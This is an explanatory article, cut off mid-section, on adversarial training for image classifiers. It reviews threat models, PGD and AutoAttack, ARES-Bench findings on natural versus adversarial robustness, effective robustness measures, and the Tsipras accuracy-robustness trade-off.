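# Adversarial Training as a General Solution for Robustness, and the Problem of Achieving Natural and Adversarial Robustness Together

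## What adversarial training does, and what a universal solution would have to do

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models harder to fool. During training, an attack program alters the inputs so that the current version of the model gets them wrong. The model then learns from the altered inputs with their correct labels. Researchers developed the method mainly on image classifiers, which sort photographs into categories, and it has become the most widely used defence against deliberately manipulated inputs.

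Researchers disagree about how far the benefits of adversarial training reach. A classifier that resists an attacker may or may not do better in fog, at an unusual camera angle or against a kind of attack missing from its training, and it may make more mistakes on ordinary pictures. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) tested 55 classifiers for *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*. They wrote that adversarial training is "not a universally applicable solution for improving model robustness", and that achieving robustness to attackers and to natural changes together "remains an open problem".

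### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that has been deliberately altered, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that a change too small to see could make a network predict almost anything. The same altered images often fooled other networks, even ones trained on different images.

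The usual illustration of an adversarial example is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint pattern to the photograph, and GoogLeNet, a strong image classifier of the time, labelled the result a gibbon. The pattern changed each colour value by 0.007 on the network's internal scale, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. Surveys such as *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) still reprint the picture.

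Goodfellow and his co-authors explained why such small changes can fool a model by considering one that multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who moves every value by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the total by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of input values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so tiny changes to each can add up to a large change in the total. Random noise of the same size does much less harm because its effects tend to cancel. Goodfellow and his colleagues argued that neural networks behave enough like these simple sums for the same attack to work on them. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, computes how the model's error would respond to each input value and moves every value by ε in the direction that increases the error.

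A model's robustness can only be judged against a threat model, which is the set of changes an attacker may make to an input. Most research limits the size of the change, measured in some norm, to a perturbation budget ε. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. Budgets are written as fractions like 8/255 because pixel values run from 0 to 255 in an image file and are then scaled to run from 0 to 1.

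*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard with fixed perturbation budgets. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten categories, the budget is 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 categories, the ℓ∞ budget is 4/255. The attacker knows everything about the model, and the budgets are meant to be small enough that the correct label never changes.

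Neither of the two CIFAR-10 threat models contains the other. Moving all 3,072 colour values of an image by the full 8/255 that the ℓ∞ budget allows produces a change with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. Using the whole ℓ2 budget on a single value can move it by half its range, about sixteen times what the ℓ∞ budget allows. Croce and colleagues concede that resistance to small changes of this kind is necessary for robustness but not sufficient.

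### The objective, and one step of training

Standard training looks for model weights that make the average loss small on unaltered data, the loss being a number that measures how wrong the model's output is. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

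Here x is an image, y its correct label, θ the model's weights, δ the attacker's change and L the loss. The inner maximum is the loss under the worst change that the budget allows. The outer minimization finds the weights that make this worst-case loss smallest on average over the data. The formula is attractive because a small enough inner maximum for an image guarantees that no change within the budget can make the model misclassify it. This guarantee does not extend to changes outside the budget.

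For a large network nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so training approximates it. The standard tool is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which amounts to the fast gradient sign method repeated in small steps:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\left(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\right)$$

The step size is α, and Π stands for clipping the result back into the budget. (The name is confusing, since the attack climbs the loss. Descent refers to the loss with its sign reversed.)

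The CIFAR-10 recipe of Mądry and colleagues uses an attack with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale and seven steps of size 2. If one colour value in a picture of a frog is 120, the attack can change it to anything from 112 to 128. The attack first shifts every value in the picture by a random amount within the budget, which might move this one to 125. It then runs the picture through the network, computes the loss for the label "frog", and works backwards to find whether a small increase in each colour value would raise or lower the loss. It moves every value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss, and in this example the 125 becomes 127. Another step in the same direction would take it to 129, which is over budget, so the attack clips it to 128. Values must also stay between 0 and 255, so one that started at 250 can rise by at most 5.

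After seven steps, the picture still looks like a frog to a person, but the network's loss on it has usually gone up a good deal. The weights stay fixed during these steps. The program then computes the loss on the altered picture, still labeled "frog", and adjusts the weights to reduce it, as standard training would with the original. The next time the same picture is used, the weights have changed, and the attack starts again from a new random point.

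This last step isn't obviously sound, because the weights move to counter one particular attack while the attacker can choose another. Danskin's theorem shows that, for smooth functions, adjusting the weights against the worst change reduces the worst-case loss. Neural networks aren't smooth in the required sense and PGD finds only approximately worst changes, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply. Mądry and colleagues found in experiments that the loss on attacked images still fell steadily.

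Adversarial training takes more computation than standard training because each attack step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network. The seven-step recipe needs eight such rounds for every one in standard training. Liu and colleagues, working on the much larger ImageNet, cut the attack to three steps, each two-thirds of the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues had used one step and trained on an equal mixture of clean and altered images. One step takes less computation, but Mądry and colleagues found that, with large budgets, the network can learn to handle only the narrow set of images that a one-step attack produces and remain defenceless against PGD.

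### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every change the threat model allows. Because the definition covers every allowed change, computing it exactly is intractable in general for the usual norms, even for networks with a single layer. In practice, researchers attack each test image and count the ones the model still classifies correctly.

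That count is an upper bound on the true figure. A successful attack proves that the model fails on an image, but a failed attack does not rule out that a better one would succeed, so the count drops as attacks improve. With the same weights and the same budget, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network scored 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Certification methods give a lower bound, often a very pessimistic one, by proving for some images that no permitted change can alter the model's answer.

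A weaker attack gives a looser upper bound, and can make a useless defence look good. PGD, for example, can fail when a network assigns nearly all its probability to one answer, because the usual loss goes flat and the gradient rounds to zero in computer arithmetic, leaving no direction to follow. Multiplying the network's raw scores by a large constant is enough to cause this, without changing any of its decisions.

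Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack to catch such cases. It runs four attacks one after another, each on the images that survived the last:

1. a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size;
2. the same with a different loss, one that rescaling the scores cannot flatten;
3. an attack that searches for the smallest change that flips the label;
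4. a random search that uses no gradients at all.

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail. Croce and Hein used it to re-test 49 published models without random components, and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all cases but one. A CIFAR-10 model from Mądry's group fell from 47.04% to 44.04%, and another defence fell from 31.4% to zero. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test, not as the strongest possible attack. RobustBench adopted it, and *VanillaBench* (2026) still describes the RobustBench leaderboard as the most widely used standardised benchmark, but objects that it lists no standard-trained models to show how much accuracy the robust models give up.

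### Robustness when nobody is attacking

Natural robustness is the ability to stay accurate when inputs change for reasons other than an attack, such as a different camera, setting, picture style or weather. Such a difference between training data and later data is called distribution shift. Measuring natural robustness is much simpler than measuring robust accuracy, because it doesn't require searching for a worst case. Researchers collect or generate shifted images once and report the average accuracy on them. For models trained on ImageNet, they mostly use seven test sets.

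- ImageNet-V2: Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the original collection procedure to get 10,000 new photographs.
- ObjectNet: 50,000 images that Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, collected with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints.
- ImageNet-A: Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, kept 7,500 unaltered photographs that ResNet-50, a common network, got wrong.
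- ImageNet-R: 30,000 cartoons, artworks and other renditions of 200 ImageNet categories, from *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020).
- ImageNet-C: Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 kinds of synthetic noise, blur, weather and digital damage at five severities.
- ImageNet-Sketch: 50,000 black-and-white, sketch-like images of all 1,000 categories, from Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*.
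- Stylized-ImageNet: *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) introduced these ImageNet pictures, in which style transfer overwrites the textures and leaves the shapes.

Scores on ImageNet-C are often mean corruption errors, which divide a model's error on each corruption by that of AlexNet, an older network, and average the ratios. Lower is better, but Liu and colleagues subtract the figure from one so that higher is better. They also use an eighth set, ImageNet-V, and count it as a test of natural robustness even though an attack algorithm selected the viewpoints shown in its 10,000 images.

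ImageNet-A consists of unaltered photographs, so it tests natural robustness, despite the term "natural adversarial examples" in its paper. The selection removed every image that ResNet-50 classified correctly, so a standard ResNet-50 scores near zero by construction. We therefore learn very little by comparing it with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on this dataset.

The word "natural" is even more likely to mislead. Many papers on adversarial training use "natural accuracy" for accuracy on unaltered test images from the same source as the training data, and Mądry and colleagues label that row of their results "Natural". "Clean accuracy" is a less ambiguous name. A paper that reports a trade-off between natural and robust accuracy usually compares clean images with attacked ones, and may contain no evidence about accuracy on foggy images or sketches.

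### Four requirements

Taken literally, the claim that adversarial training is not universally applicable is modest, because one clear failure would establish it. Liu and colleagues found such a failure when their models lost accuracy on most naturally shifted test sets. It is more useful to know where the method fails and how badly.

The word "universal" already had a narrower sense in this field. Mądry and colleagues headed a section "Towards Universally Robust Networks?" and called PGD a universal adversary. They meant that a network trained to resist PGD should resist any attack that relies on gradients within the same threat model, and they did not consider changes in weather or camera angle. They supported the conjecture by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and finding that it nearly always ended at a similar loss.

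A universal solution in the wider sense would have to keep clean accuracy, improve accuracy under natural shifts, resist attacks that were not part of training, and work outside image classification. Meeting one of these requirements does not ensure meeting the others. A classifier could keep its clean accuracy and resist the attack it was trained against, yet misread road signs in fog. Another could resist attacks in every norm but lose accuracy on ordinary photographs.

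The objective does protect clean accuracy to some extent. The attacker can leave the image unchanged, so the worst-case loss is never smaller than the loss on the clean image, and a network that brought the worst-case loss close to zero would bring the clean loss close to zero too. But on hard tasks the worst-case loss stays well above zero, and then training will increase errors on clean images wherever doing so reduces errors on attacked images by more.

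Natural shifts such as fog or a new viewpoint typically change many pixels by far more than 8/255. The shifted image then falls outside the set over which adversarial training takes its maximum, so the training objective does not directly reward accuracy on it. Any benefit has to be a by-product, for instance because the network has come to depend more on shapes than on fine texture, and by-products can also be harmful. Measuring these effects requires accounting for changes in clean accuracy. Recht and colleagues found that across ImageNet models, accuracy on ImageNet-V2 changes by about 1.1 points for each point of clean accuracy. If adversarial training lowers a model's clean accuracy by ten points, this trend alone predicts a loss of about eleven points on ImageNet-V2. Only a departure from that figure would suggest that the training had changed how the model handles the shift.

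New attacks are a problem when they fall outside the threat model. A larger budget, a different norm, a small rotation or a change of colours can each produce an image outside the set over which the inner maximum is taken. The training objective neither guarantees nor rules out robustness to such images, so it has to be tested experimentally.

The problem is harder to state outside image classification. Adversarial training requires inputs that an attack can change by small amounts, and a set of changes that leaves the right answer the same. Pixels suit this well, but words can't be changed by a fraction, so one of the methods that Zhao and colleagues describe for language models perturbs the numerical vectors that represent words instead. Malware can be altered only in ways that keep it working as malware. Their survey lists applications from malware detection to robot learning and stock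 price prediction, so the procedure can be adapted to other fields. Many of those applications, though, aim to reduce overfitting or bias, and success at that is not evidence that a model can resist an attacker.

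## What a benchmark of 55 image classifiers found

The conclusion that adversarial training is not a universal solution comes from ARES-Bench, a benchmark that Liu and colleagues ran on ImageNet. They tested each model both under attack and on naturally shifted images, so their results show what a network gains and loses from adversarial training compared with standard training. On the shifted images, most networks lost more than they gained. But the outcome varied greatly between test sets, and much of the loss accompanied lower accuracy on clean images.

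### The models and the tests

The 55 classifiers belong to two broad families, convolutional networks and transformers. Convolutional networks pass small filters over an image. The benchmark includes older ones, such as VGG and ResNet, and the newer ConvNext, which uses several design choices from transformers. Transformers divide an image into patches and learn how strongly each patch should influence the others. The most important here are ViT, the original vision transformer, and Swin, which processes an image in a hierarchy of stages. A final S, B or L in a model's name stands for small, base or large.

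Liu and colleagues compared four ways of training these networks:

- standard training on ImageNet's labelled photographs (24 models);
- pre-training on ImageNet-21K, a collection of 14 million images in about 21,000 categories, before training on ImageNet itself (9 models);
- self-supervised learning, in which the network first learns from images without their labels, for instance by filling in hidden patches (3 models);
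- adversarial training (19 models).

The benchmark includes 19 adversarially trained models. Twelve were trained for it, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, and the other seven came from earlier projects. Adversarial training took too much computation to do for every architecture.

The benchmark then tested each model on ten natural test sets. Three contain ordinary photographs: the ImageNet validation set, which measures clean accuracy; ImageNet-Real, which has the same photographs with revised labels; and ImageNet-V2. Liu and colleagues include ImageNet-V2 in this group because they treat it as coming from the same source as the training data, although models consistently score lower on it. The seven shifted sets are ObjectNet, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-V, ImageNet-C, Stylized-ImageNet and ImageNet-Sketch.

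Liu and colleagues estimated robust accuracy by running AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255 on 1,000 randomly chosen validation images. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so small differences in robust accuracy mean little.

### Results for four networks

The table gives scores for two convolutional networks and two transformers. The ten-set average is the unweighted mean over all the natural test sets. Liu and colleagues published exact robust accuracy figures only for the adversarially trained models and plotted the other models' results as curves.

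| Network | Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Ten-set average | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Standard | 75.9 | 34.1 | – |
| ResNet-50 | Self-supervised | 74.6 | 34.2 | – |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 66.1 | 30.2 | 34.1 |
| ConvNextL | Standard | 84.3 | 51.0 | – |
| ConvNextL | Pre-trained | 86.6 | 57.4 | – |
| ConvNextL | Adversarial | 78.1 | 44.4 | 60.1 |
| SwinB | Standard | 83.4 | 46.7 | – |
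| SwinB | Pre-trained | 85.1 | 53.3 | – |
| SwinB | Adversarial | 76.8 | 42.0 | 57.3 |
| ViTB | Standard | 75.8 | 35.8 | – |
| ViTB | Pre-trained | 84.6 | 51.9 | – |
| ViTB | Self-supervised | 83.6 | 48.1 | – |
| ViTB | Adversarial | 73.4 | 39.1 | 49.7 |

Adversarial training lowered SwinB's ten-set average by 4.7 points, while pre-training raised it by 6.6. But Liu and colleagues found that adversarially trained models did better under attack than standard and pre-trained ones. The adversarially trained SwinB still classified 57.3% of the images correctly under attack. Pre-training made ViTs more resistant to attacks but Swins less resistant. None of the four kinds of training was best for both natural and adversarial robustness.

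Liu and colleagues call this an "inherent trade-off" for a given architecture, but their evidence doesn't show that it is inherent. They trained all twelve of their own models with one budget and much the same recipe, and a different budget may well give a different trade-off. The benchmark also includes a ResNet-152 that other researchers had trained with a larger budget. Compared with Liu and colleagues' own adversarially trained ResNet-152, it scored lower on all ten natural test sets and under attack at 4/255, but higher under attack at 8/255. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two models differ in more than the budget.

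### Gains on drawings, losses on unusual viewpoints

An average over ten test sets hides differences between them, so the next table shows how many points each network gained or lost on each test set when adversarial training replaced standard training. The last column shows how many of all 14 architectures with both versions in the benchmark scored higher after adversarial training.

| Test set | ResNet-50 | ConvNextL | SwinB | ViTB | Architectures that gained (of 14) |
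|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | −9.8 | −6.2 | −6.6 | −2.4 | 0 |
| ObjectNet | −8.8 | −9.4 | −10.0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| ImageNet-V | −5.0 | −9.2 | −8.4 | −3.9 | 0 |
| ImageNet-A | +2.5 | −27.2 | −22.7 | −2.5 | 1 |
| ImageNet-C | −8.0 | −14.7 | −6.3 | +2.3 | 1 |
| ImageNet-R | +4.9 | +5.9 | +6.9 | +17.9 | 13 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | +5.8 | +1.3 | +4.8 | +11.3 | 11 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | −1.2 | +5.0 | +6.9 | +12.0 | 8 |

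Adversarial training improved accuracy on cartoons, paintings, sketches and pictures with their textures replaced. It reduced accuracy for every architecture on ObjectNet and ImageNet-V, which show objects in odd positions or from odd angles. It also reduced accuracy on the hard photographs of ImageNet-A and nearly always on the noise, blur and other corruptions of ImageNet-C.

ResNet-50's gain on ImageNet-A is an artefact of how the dataset's images were selected, which left the standard version with a score of 0.1%. Wide-ResNet-50, a wider version of the same network, is the only architecture that lost accuracy on ImageNet-R. Its standard version is unusually accurate for a ResNet, at 81.5% on clean images, and adversarial training lowered that by 11.4 points.

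Liu and colleagues attribute the pattern to networks relying less on texture and more on shape. A sketch or a cartoon keeps an object's outline but loses most of its surface detail, so a network that relies more on outlines should do better on it. Their measurements of which image frequencies each network uses are consistent with this explanation. Relying on shape would help much less with a chair lying on its side, because its outline has changed. Earlier researchers had argued that adversarial training makes networks depend on features more like those that people use, so Liu and colleagues expected it to improve performance under natural shifts in general, but they found improvement only for changes of style.

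Liu and colleagues conclude that adversarially trained models generalize especially poorly to "changes in viewpoint and style transfer". The scores support this for viewpoint, but for style the scores mostly show the reverse, as Liu and colleagues themselves point out earlier in the paper. They may have had absolute scores in mind, since Stylized-ImageNet is hard for every model in the benchmark and the best score on it is 30.1%. But adversarial training can still help on a test set that is hard for all models.

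The pattern does not seem specific to one group's training runs. ARES-Bench includes three adversarially trained ResNet-50s, each from a different source. All three score between 8.0% and 9.1% on ObjectNet, where the standard network scores 17.9%, and between 38.3% and 40.3% on ImageNet-R, where it scores 35.4%. The three XciT transformers, which also came from outside sources, are a partial exception. They gain on ImageNet-R but lose about a point or less on Stylized-ImageNet, and none gains on ImageNet-Sketch.

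### The average over shifted images only

Because three of the ten test sets contain ordinary photographs, the ten-set average partly measures clean accuracy. An average over the seven shifted sets is a better test of the headline claim. Liu and colleagues do not report that average, so we calculated the figures below from their published scores.

The standard SwinB averages 32.0 on the seven sets of shifted images, and the adversarially trained version averages 27.9. This 4.1-point drop is slightly smaller than the 4.7-point drop in the ten-set average. The adversarially trained version scores lower on ObjectNet (15.5, down from 25.5), ImageNet-A (13.1, from 35.8), ImageNet-V (11.8, from 20.2) and ImageNet-C (39.3, from 45.6). It scores higher on ImageNet-R (53.5, up from 46.6), Stylized-ImageNet (22.7, from 17.9) and ImageNet-Sketch (39.3, from 32.4).

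| Network | Standard, seven shifted sets | Adversarial, seven shifted sets | Change | Change in ten-set average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 17.1 | 15.7 | −1.4 | −3.9 |
| ConvNextL | 37.6 | 30.7 | −6.9 | −6.6 |
| SwinB | 32.0 | 27.9 | −4.1 | −4.7 |
| ViTB | 19.9 | 25.2 | +5.2 | +3.3 |

The main finding holds for three of the four networks, but only barely for ResNet-50. About three-quarters of the drop in ResNet-50's ten-set average came from ordinary photographs. The seven-set average fell for 12 of the 14 architectures and rose for the other two, ViTS and ViTB.

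These averages are rough, partly because they combine six accuracies with an ImageNet-C figure that is 1 minus the mean corruption error. SwinB's 45.6, for example, does not mean that it classified 45.6% of the corrupted images correctly. Leaving out the ImageNet-C figure doesn't change the direction of the result for any of the four networks, though ResNet-50's loss shrinks to 0.3 points.

ImageNet-A affects the average more. SwinB lost 28.8 points in total over the seven sets, 22.7 of them on ImageNet-A. Without that dataset, its average loss would be only about one point. ConvNextL's would halve to 3.5 points, while ResNet-50's would grow to about two. Because the average depends so much on which datasets the benchmark includes, the closest test set is a better guide to whether adversarial training will help on a particular kind of image.

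### Why the vision transformers improved

ViTS and ViTB are the only architectures whose averages rose. Liu and colleagues conjecture that adversarial examples served as data augmentation, meaning extra training images made by altering existing ones. A convolutional network has useful built-in assumptions, such as that neighbouring pixels are related and that an object can appear anywhere in the picture. A ViT has fewer such assumptions and must learn more from its data, so it may benefit more from varied training images.

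Another possible explanation is that the standard ViTs were poorly trained, which would have made them easy to beat. Several of the benchmark's results suggest this. The standard ViTB reaches 75.8% clean accuracy, about the same as ResNet-50, which has less than a third as many parameters. ViTL has more than three times as many parameters as ViTB but does slightly worse, at 75.2%. Swin and XciT transformers of about ViTB's size reach more than 82% with standard training.

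The self-supervised ViTB is the most informative comparison because it has the same architecture and did not use the larger ImageNet-21K collection. Its clean accuracy is 83.6%, and it averages 33.8 over the seven shifted sets, against 25.2 for the adversarially trained version. A ViTB trained without an adversary can therefore do far better on shifted images than the benchmark's standard model did. Compared with the self-supervised version, adversarial training would appear to lower the average by 8.6 points.

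The standard and adversarially trained models may have been trained very differently. Liu and colleagues trained their adversarial transformers for 300 passes through the data and used several techniques that reduce overfitting, including RandAugment, which applies random transformations to the images, and Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. They took most of their standard models ready-made and do not describe how the standard ViTs were trained. If those models were trained with less augmentation, some of the apparent gains from adversarial training came from the rest of the recipe.

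An experiment on SwinS indicates the size of such effects. Liu and colleagues kept the same attack and added RandAugment, Mixup, softened labels and averaging of the weights over time. Clean accuracy rose from 73.9% to 76.6%, and robust accuracy from 48.7% to 55.6%. They did not report how these additions affected performance on the shifted test sets.

The two explanations are partly compatible. A poorly trained ViT would lack the kind of variety that adversarial examples might supply. Training a ViTB with the full recipe but no attack would show whether ordinary augmentation supplies it as well or better. *RobustART* (2021), an earlier ImageNet benchmark, aligned training settings when it compared architectures. Liu and colleagues criticise that choice because it leaves out the strongest models. The criticism is fair if the aim is to rank the best available models, but isolating the effect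 of adversarial training requires matched settings.

ViTB is less of an exception than its average suggests. Like other networks, it lost accuracy on ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-V, and made nearly all of its gains on the three style datasets. Its gains were much larger than other networks' and its losses smaller, but a weak starting point could account for both.

### Accounting for lower clean accuracy

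All 14 architectures also lost clean accuracy, which alone would lower their scores on shifted images. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a way to separate this effect from a change in robustness. They evaluated 204 ImageNet models, 86 of them with some technique meant to improve robustness, and began by plotting the accuracy of 78 standard models on ordinary and shifted images. On ImageNet-V2 the points lie almost exactly on a line. (Taori and colleagues fitted it after converting the accuracies to log-odds, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%.) The line gives the shifted accuracy that one would expect from a standard model with a given clean accuracy, and a model's effective robustness is its distance above or below it:

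$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on ordinary images, acc₂ is its accuracy on shifted ones, and β is the shifted accuracy the line predicts. Taori and colleagues use two models to show why this measure is needed. One scores 80% on ordinary images and 75% on shifted ones, and the other scores 90% and 76%. The second has the higher shifted accuracy, but it loses 14 points under the shift while the first loses five, so it is odd to call the second more robust.

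High effective robustness can still be useless. A technique might lower both accuracies and lower the ordinary one by so much that the model ends up above the line. Taori and colleagues therefore also define relative robustness, which is the shifted accuracy of the altered model f′ minus that of the original:

$$\tau(f')=\mathrm{acc}_2(f')-\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$$

A worthwhile technique should make both ρ and τ positive. The gains and losses in ARES-Bench are values of τ. A developer can use them to see how adversarial training will affect a given architecture, but not whether the trained model handles a shift worse than its clean accuracy would predict.

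Taori and colleagues found that the two measures often disagree for adversarially trained models. One of their tests used short video clips and counted a model as correct only if it correctly classified every frame in a group of up to about 20 similar neighbouring frames. On two such datasets, adversarially trained models had average effective robustness of 6.7 and 4.9 points, but the ResNet-50s among them had average relative robustness of −8.5 and −0.7 points. The adversarially trained models' answers changed less from frame to frame than their accuracy would predict, but the ResNet-50s still got fewer clips right on average than the standard ResNet-50.

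On ImageNet-R, one adversarially trained model showed gains on both measures, with effective robustness of 22.7 points and relative robustness of 5.7. Liu and colleagues later found similar gains on the same dataset. However, Taori and colleagues found practically no correlation between effective robustness to attacks and effective robustness to the distribution shift in ImageNet-V2 (r = −0.05), and a weak negative correlation for ObjectNet (r = −0.26).

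The ARES-Bench scores allow a simple version of this check for ImageNet-V2. Recht and colleagues found that accuracy on ImageNet-V2 changes by 1.1 points for each point of clean accuracy. SwinB lost 6.6 points of clean accuracy with adversarial training, so the trend predicts a loss of 7.3 points on ImageNet-V2, and the actual loss was 7.8. The predicted loss for ResNet-50 was 10.8 points and the actual loss was 10.3. For ConvNextL, the prediction was 6.8 and the actual loss was 8.0. Adversarial training therefore seems to have had little effect on this dataset beyond making the models less accurate in general.

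Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than a ResNet-50 score close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above that level, each additional point of accuracy on ordinary images of the same categories comes with at least eight more points on ImageNet-A. SwinB's clean accuracy fell from well above ResNet-50's to just above it, so a large drop on ImageNet-A is expected. Its 22.7-point drop there, the largest part of its loss across the seven sets, is therefore weak evidence of any special difficulty with hard photographs.

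The adversarially trained SwinB and the standard ResNet-101 have similar clean accuracy (76.8% and 77.3%), so they can be compared on the other datasets. SwinB averages 27.9 over the seven shifted sets, and ResNet-101 averages 20.2. SwinB is ahead by 14.8 points on ImageNet-R, 13.6 on Stylized-ImageNet and 12.9 on ImageNet-Sketch, and it also leads on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-A. It is behind by 3.6 points on ObjectNet and 1.8 on ImageNet-V, so in this comparison adversarial training seems to hurt only on unusual positions and viewpoints.

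But Swin is also a newer architecture than ResNet, and a different training recipe may account for part of the lead. The adversarially trained SwinS and the standard ViTB are both transformers and have the same clean accuracy, 75.8%. SwinS is again far ahead on the style datasets and behind on ImageNet-V, but this time it leads on ObjectNet, by 15.3% to 13.2%. Whether adversarial training appears to help or hurt on ObjectNet therefore depends on which standard model it is compared with.

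ARES-Bench can't settle this because it has no suitable baseline. The adversarially trained models have clean accuracies between about 63% and 79%. All the standard models in that range are VGGs, ResNets, DenseNets (another older convolutional design) or ViTs, while the standard ConvNexts and Swins all score above 83%. A fairer test would use standard Swins made less accurate by something other than adversarial training. Taori and colleagues made such models for ResNet-50 by training on as little as one thirty-second of ImageNet. On ImageNet-V2, those models stayed on the line. The same might not hold for Swin and ObjectNet, but the experiment would be easy to run.

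Liu and colleagues' warning holds for someone choosing between two versions of the same network, because the adversarially trained version will usually do worse on naturally shifted photographs, whatever the reason. Whether better methods could avoid this loss depends on the reason. If most of the loss comes with lower clean accuracy, adversarial training that preserved clean accuracy should recover much of it. But in July 2026, *VanillaBench* reported that although the most recent robust models come closer to the clean accuracy of standard models than early ones did, the gap is still substantial, especially on harder datasets such as CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories of small images.

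## Whether the loss of clean accuracy is unavoidable

No training method can remove the loss of clean accuracy if it comes from the data, but a better method might if it comes from the networks or from having too few training images. Some proofs show that the loss is unavoidable, and others show that it can be avoided. They are compatible because they make different assumptions about the data and the size of the attack.

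### A task where accuracy and robustness conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and highly robust. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

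The first feature is a strong predictor, matching the label 95% of the time when p = 0.95. Each of the others is a random number with variance 1 whose mean, ηy, is shifted very slightly from zero towards the label.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.02, so that η√d = 2. A single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 50.8% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has the same mean as a single feature but a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is two standard deviations from zero. A classifier that uses the sign of this average is right about 97.7% of the time, which is more accurate than using the strong feature.

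Now let an attacker change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.04. For an input labelled +1, the attacker lowers each weak feature by 0.04, which moves its mean from 0.02 to −0.02, and the averaging classifier's accuracy falls to about 2.3%. The same attack moves the strong feature only from 1 to 0.96, so a classifier that uses only the strong feature's sign is right 95% of the time with or without an attack. By our calculation, the best possible combination of all the features reaches 99.2% on clean inputs and 9.8% under this attack.

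Tsipras and colleagues proved that no cleverer classifier can escape the conflict. Any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

against an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 2η or more. With p = 0.95 the bound is 19δ. A classifier that is 99% accurate on clean inputs can therefore be at most 19% accurate under attack, and one that is 96% accurate can reach at most 76%. The theorem assumes this particular distribution, with p at least 0.5 and below 1. It puts no limit on the classifier's complexity, the computing power or the amount of training data.

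The proof uses an attack that makes the weak features look exactly as they would for the opposite label. Suppose the strong feature is right in 9,500 of 10,000 inputs. After the attack, the weak features in those 9,500 point the opposite way from the strong feature. They then look just like the other 500 inputs without an attack, where the strong feature is wrong and the weak features are right. A classifier has to treat the two groups alike, so it can get the 9,500 right under attack only by getting the 500 wrong without one. It can therefore get at most 19 attacked inputs right for each clean input it gets wrong.

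Tsipras and colleagues analysed a support vector machine, a standard kind of linear classifier, on this task with the weak features made slightly stronger (η√d of at least 4) and p no higher than 0.975. Standard training gives it more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training makes it ignore the weak features, and its clean and robust accuracy both become p.

Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits, by training linear classifiers to tell fives from sevens. Standard training gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave no weight to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold set by the perturbation budget. Standard training on only the best-correlated pixels produced a more robust classifier than adversarial training did. Adding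 less correlated pixels raised clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy. These results closely resemble the theory, but linear classifiers are far more limited than neural networks.

### What the TRADES coefficient trades

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a model's robust error into two parts:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{rob}}(f)=\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{nat}}(f)+\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{bdy}}(f)$$

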